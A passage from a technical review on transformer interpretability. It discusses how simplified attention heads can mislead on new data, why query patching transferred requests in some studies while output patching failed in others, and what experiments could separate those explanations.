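Researchers can also be misled if they simplify a head, check the simpler version on familiar text, and assume it will match the head elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets. They reduced the second layer's queries and keys to the few directions along which they varied most.

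With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. It often disagreed with the original on new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfect. A different simplification, in which the head attends only to the highest-scoring token, also failed to match the original, but by doing slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

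Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in small models trained on Java code. Simplifying one head, which behaves like an induction head, had the largest effect when the model had to repeat an earlier word. The simplified and original models agreed on 75% of such predictions in Java and on as few as 61% in languages the models had not been trained on. The original head therefore copies more generally than its simplified version suggests. This kind of simplification discards directions that vary little on familiar data, even though they can matter on new data.

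This affects how to interpret the experiment on answer letters in Chinchilla. The three directions that Lieberum and colleagues found using the letters A to D worked poorly with random letters, which suggested that the heads are partly tied to familiar letters. But the heads might use other directions for unfamiliar letters, and the simplification would have removed those. Testing the unsimplified heads on the same random letters would show which explanation is right. However, Friedman and colleagues studied only small models and simplified one component at a time.

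### Why queries transferred and these states did not

Query patching on lists succeeds in a test much like Quirke's. The list prompt still contains its own request when the new query is patched in, so a patched query can override an explicit request in a real model. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results.

Model size is the least likely explanation for the different results, because query patching also worked in Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the Llama model in which Quirke's transfers failed.

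A better candidate explanation is that the studies moved different states. Sen Sharma and colleagues moved the head's query, so the head still read the keys and values of the new list. They also saved the query before the model added position information to it. Quirke moved the head's output, which already contains whatever the head read in the source prompt. If that includes the source prompt's numbers or wording, they will interfere with the new question.

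Another experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues supports this explanation. They moved the whole residual vector at the last two tokens from one list prompt to another, one layer at a time. In the middle layers, this made the model apply the old request to the new list about 70% of the time. In late layers, the move only copied over the old answer. So moving a state can transfer a request without isolating the query, provided the state comes from before the model has looked up the answer. Because the residual vector includes the output of every earlier head, moving it changes far more than patching one head does.

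The number of heads and how the researchers chose them could matter as much. Sen Sharma and colleagues chose their 79 filter heads by how well the heads' queries transfer as a group. Transfer worked less well when they chose the same number of heads by attention pattern or by the effect of patching each head alone. Quirke chose at most five heads, based on the damage caused by removing them. A head can be essential for reading a clock time even if the model stores "add" elsewhere, and the remaining heads can still supply "subtract".

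Wu and colleagues give an example of information that no single head carries. They searched GPT-2 small for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. Patching that direction in the combined output of one layer's heads changed the answer as predicted about 48% of the time. Patching a direction in a single head's output never worked, and patching one in the combined output of the two most important heads worked less than 20% of the time.

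The tasks also differ. The fruit is already in the list, so a head can complete the task by attending to it. The answer to a clock-time question usually has to be computed, and MLPs may do much of that computation, as Feucht and colleagues found for calendar months. Quirke's comparison prompts are closer to the list task because the answer is one of the numbers shown. But a peach is a fruit in any list, whereas a number is the largest only relative to the others, so the model cannot store "largest" at a number before it has read the rest.

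Comparison prompts could therefore help separate these explanations. Researchers could train a mask for query patching on "largest" and "smallest" in Llama-3-8B, then move the outputs of the same heads. If the queries transferred and the outputs did not, the choice of which state to move would explain Quirke's result. If neither transferred, the task would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also move the outputs of filter heads between lists that share no items, using Quirke's controls, to test whether moving outputs can override an explicit request.
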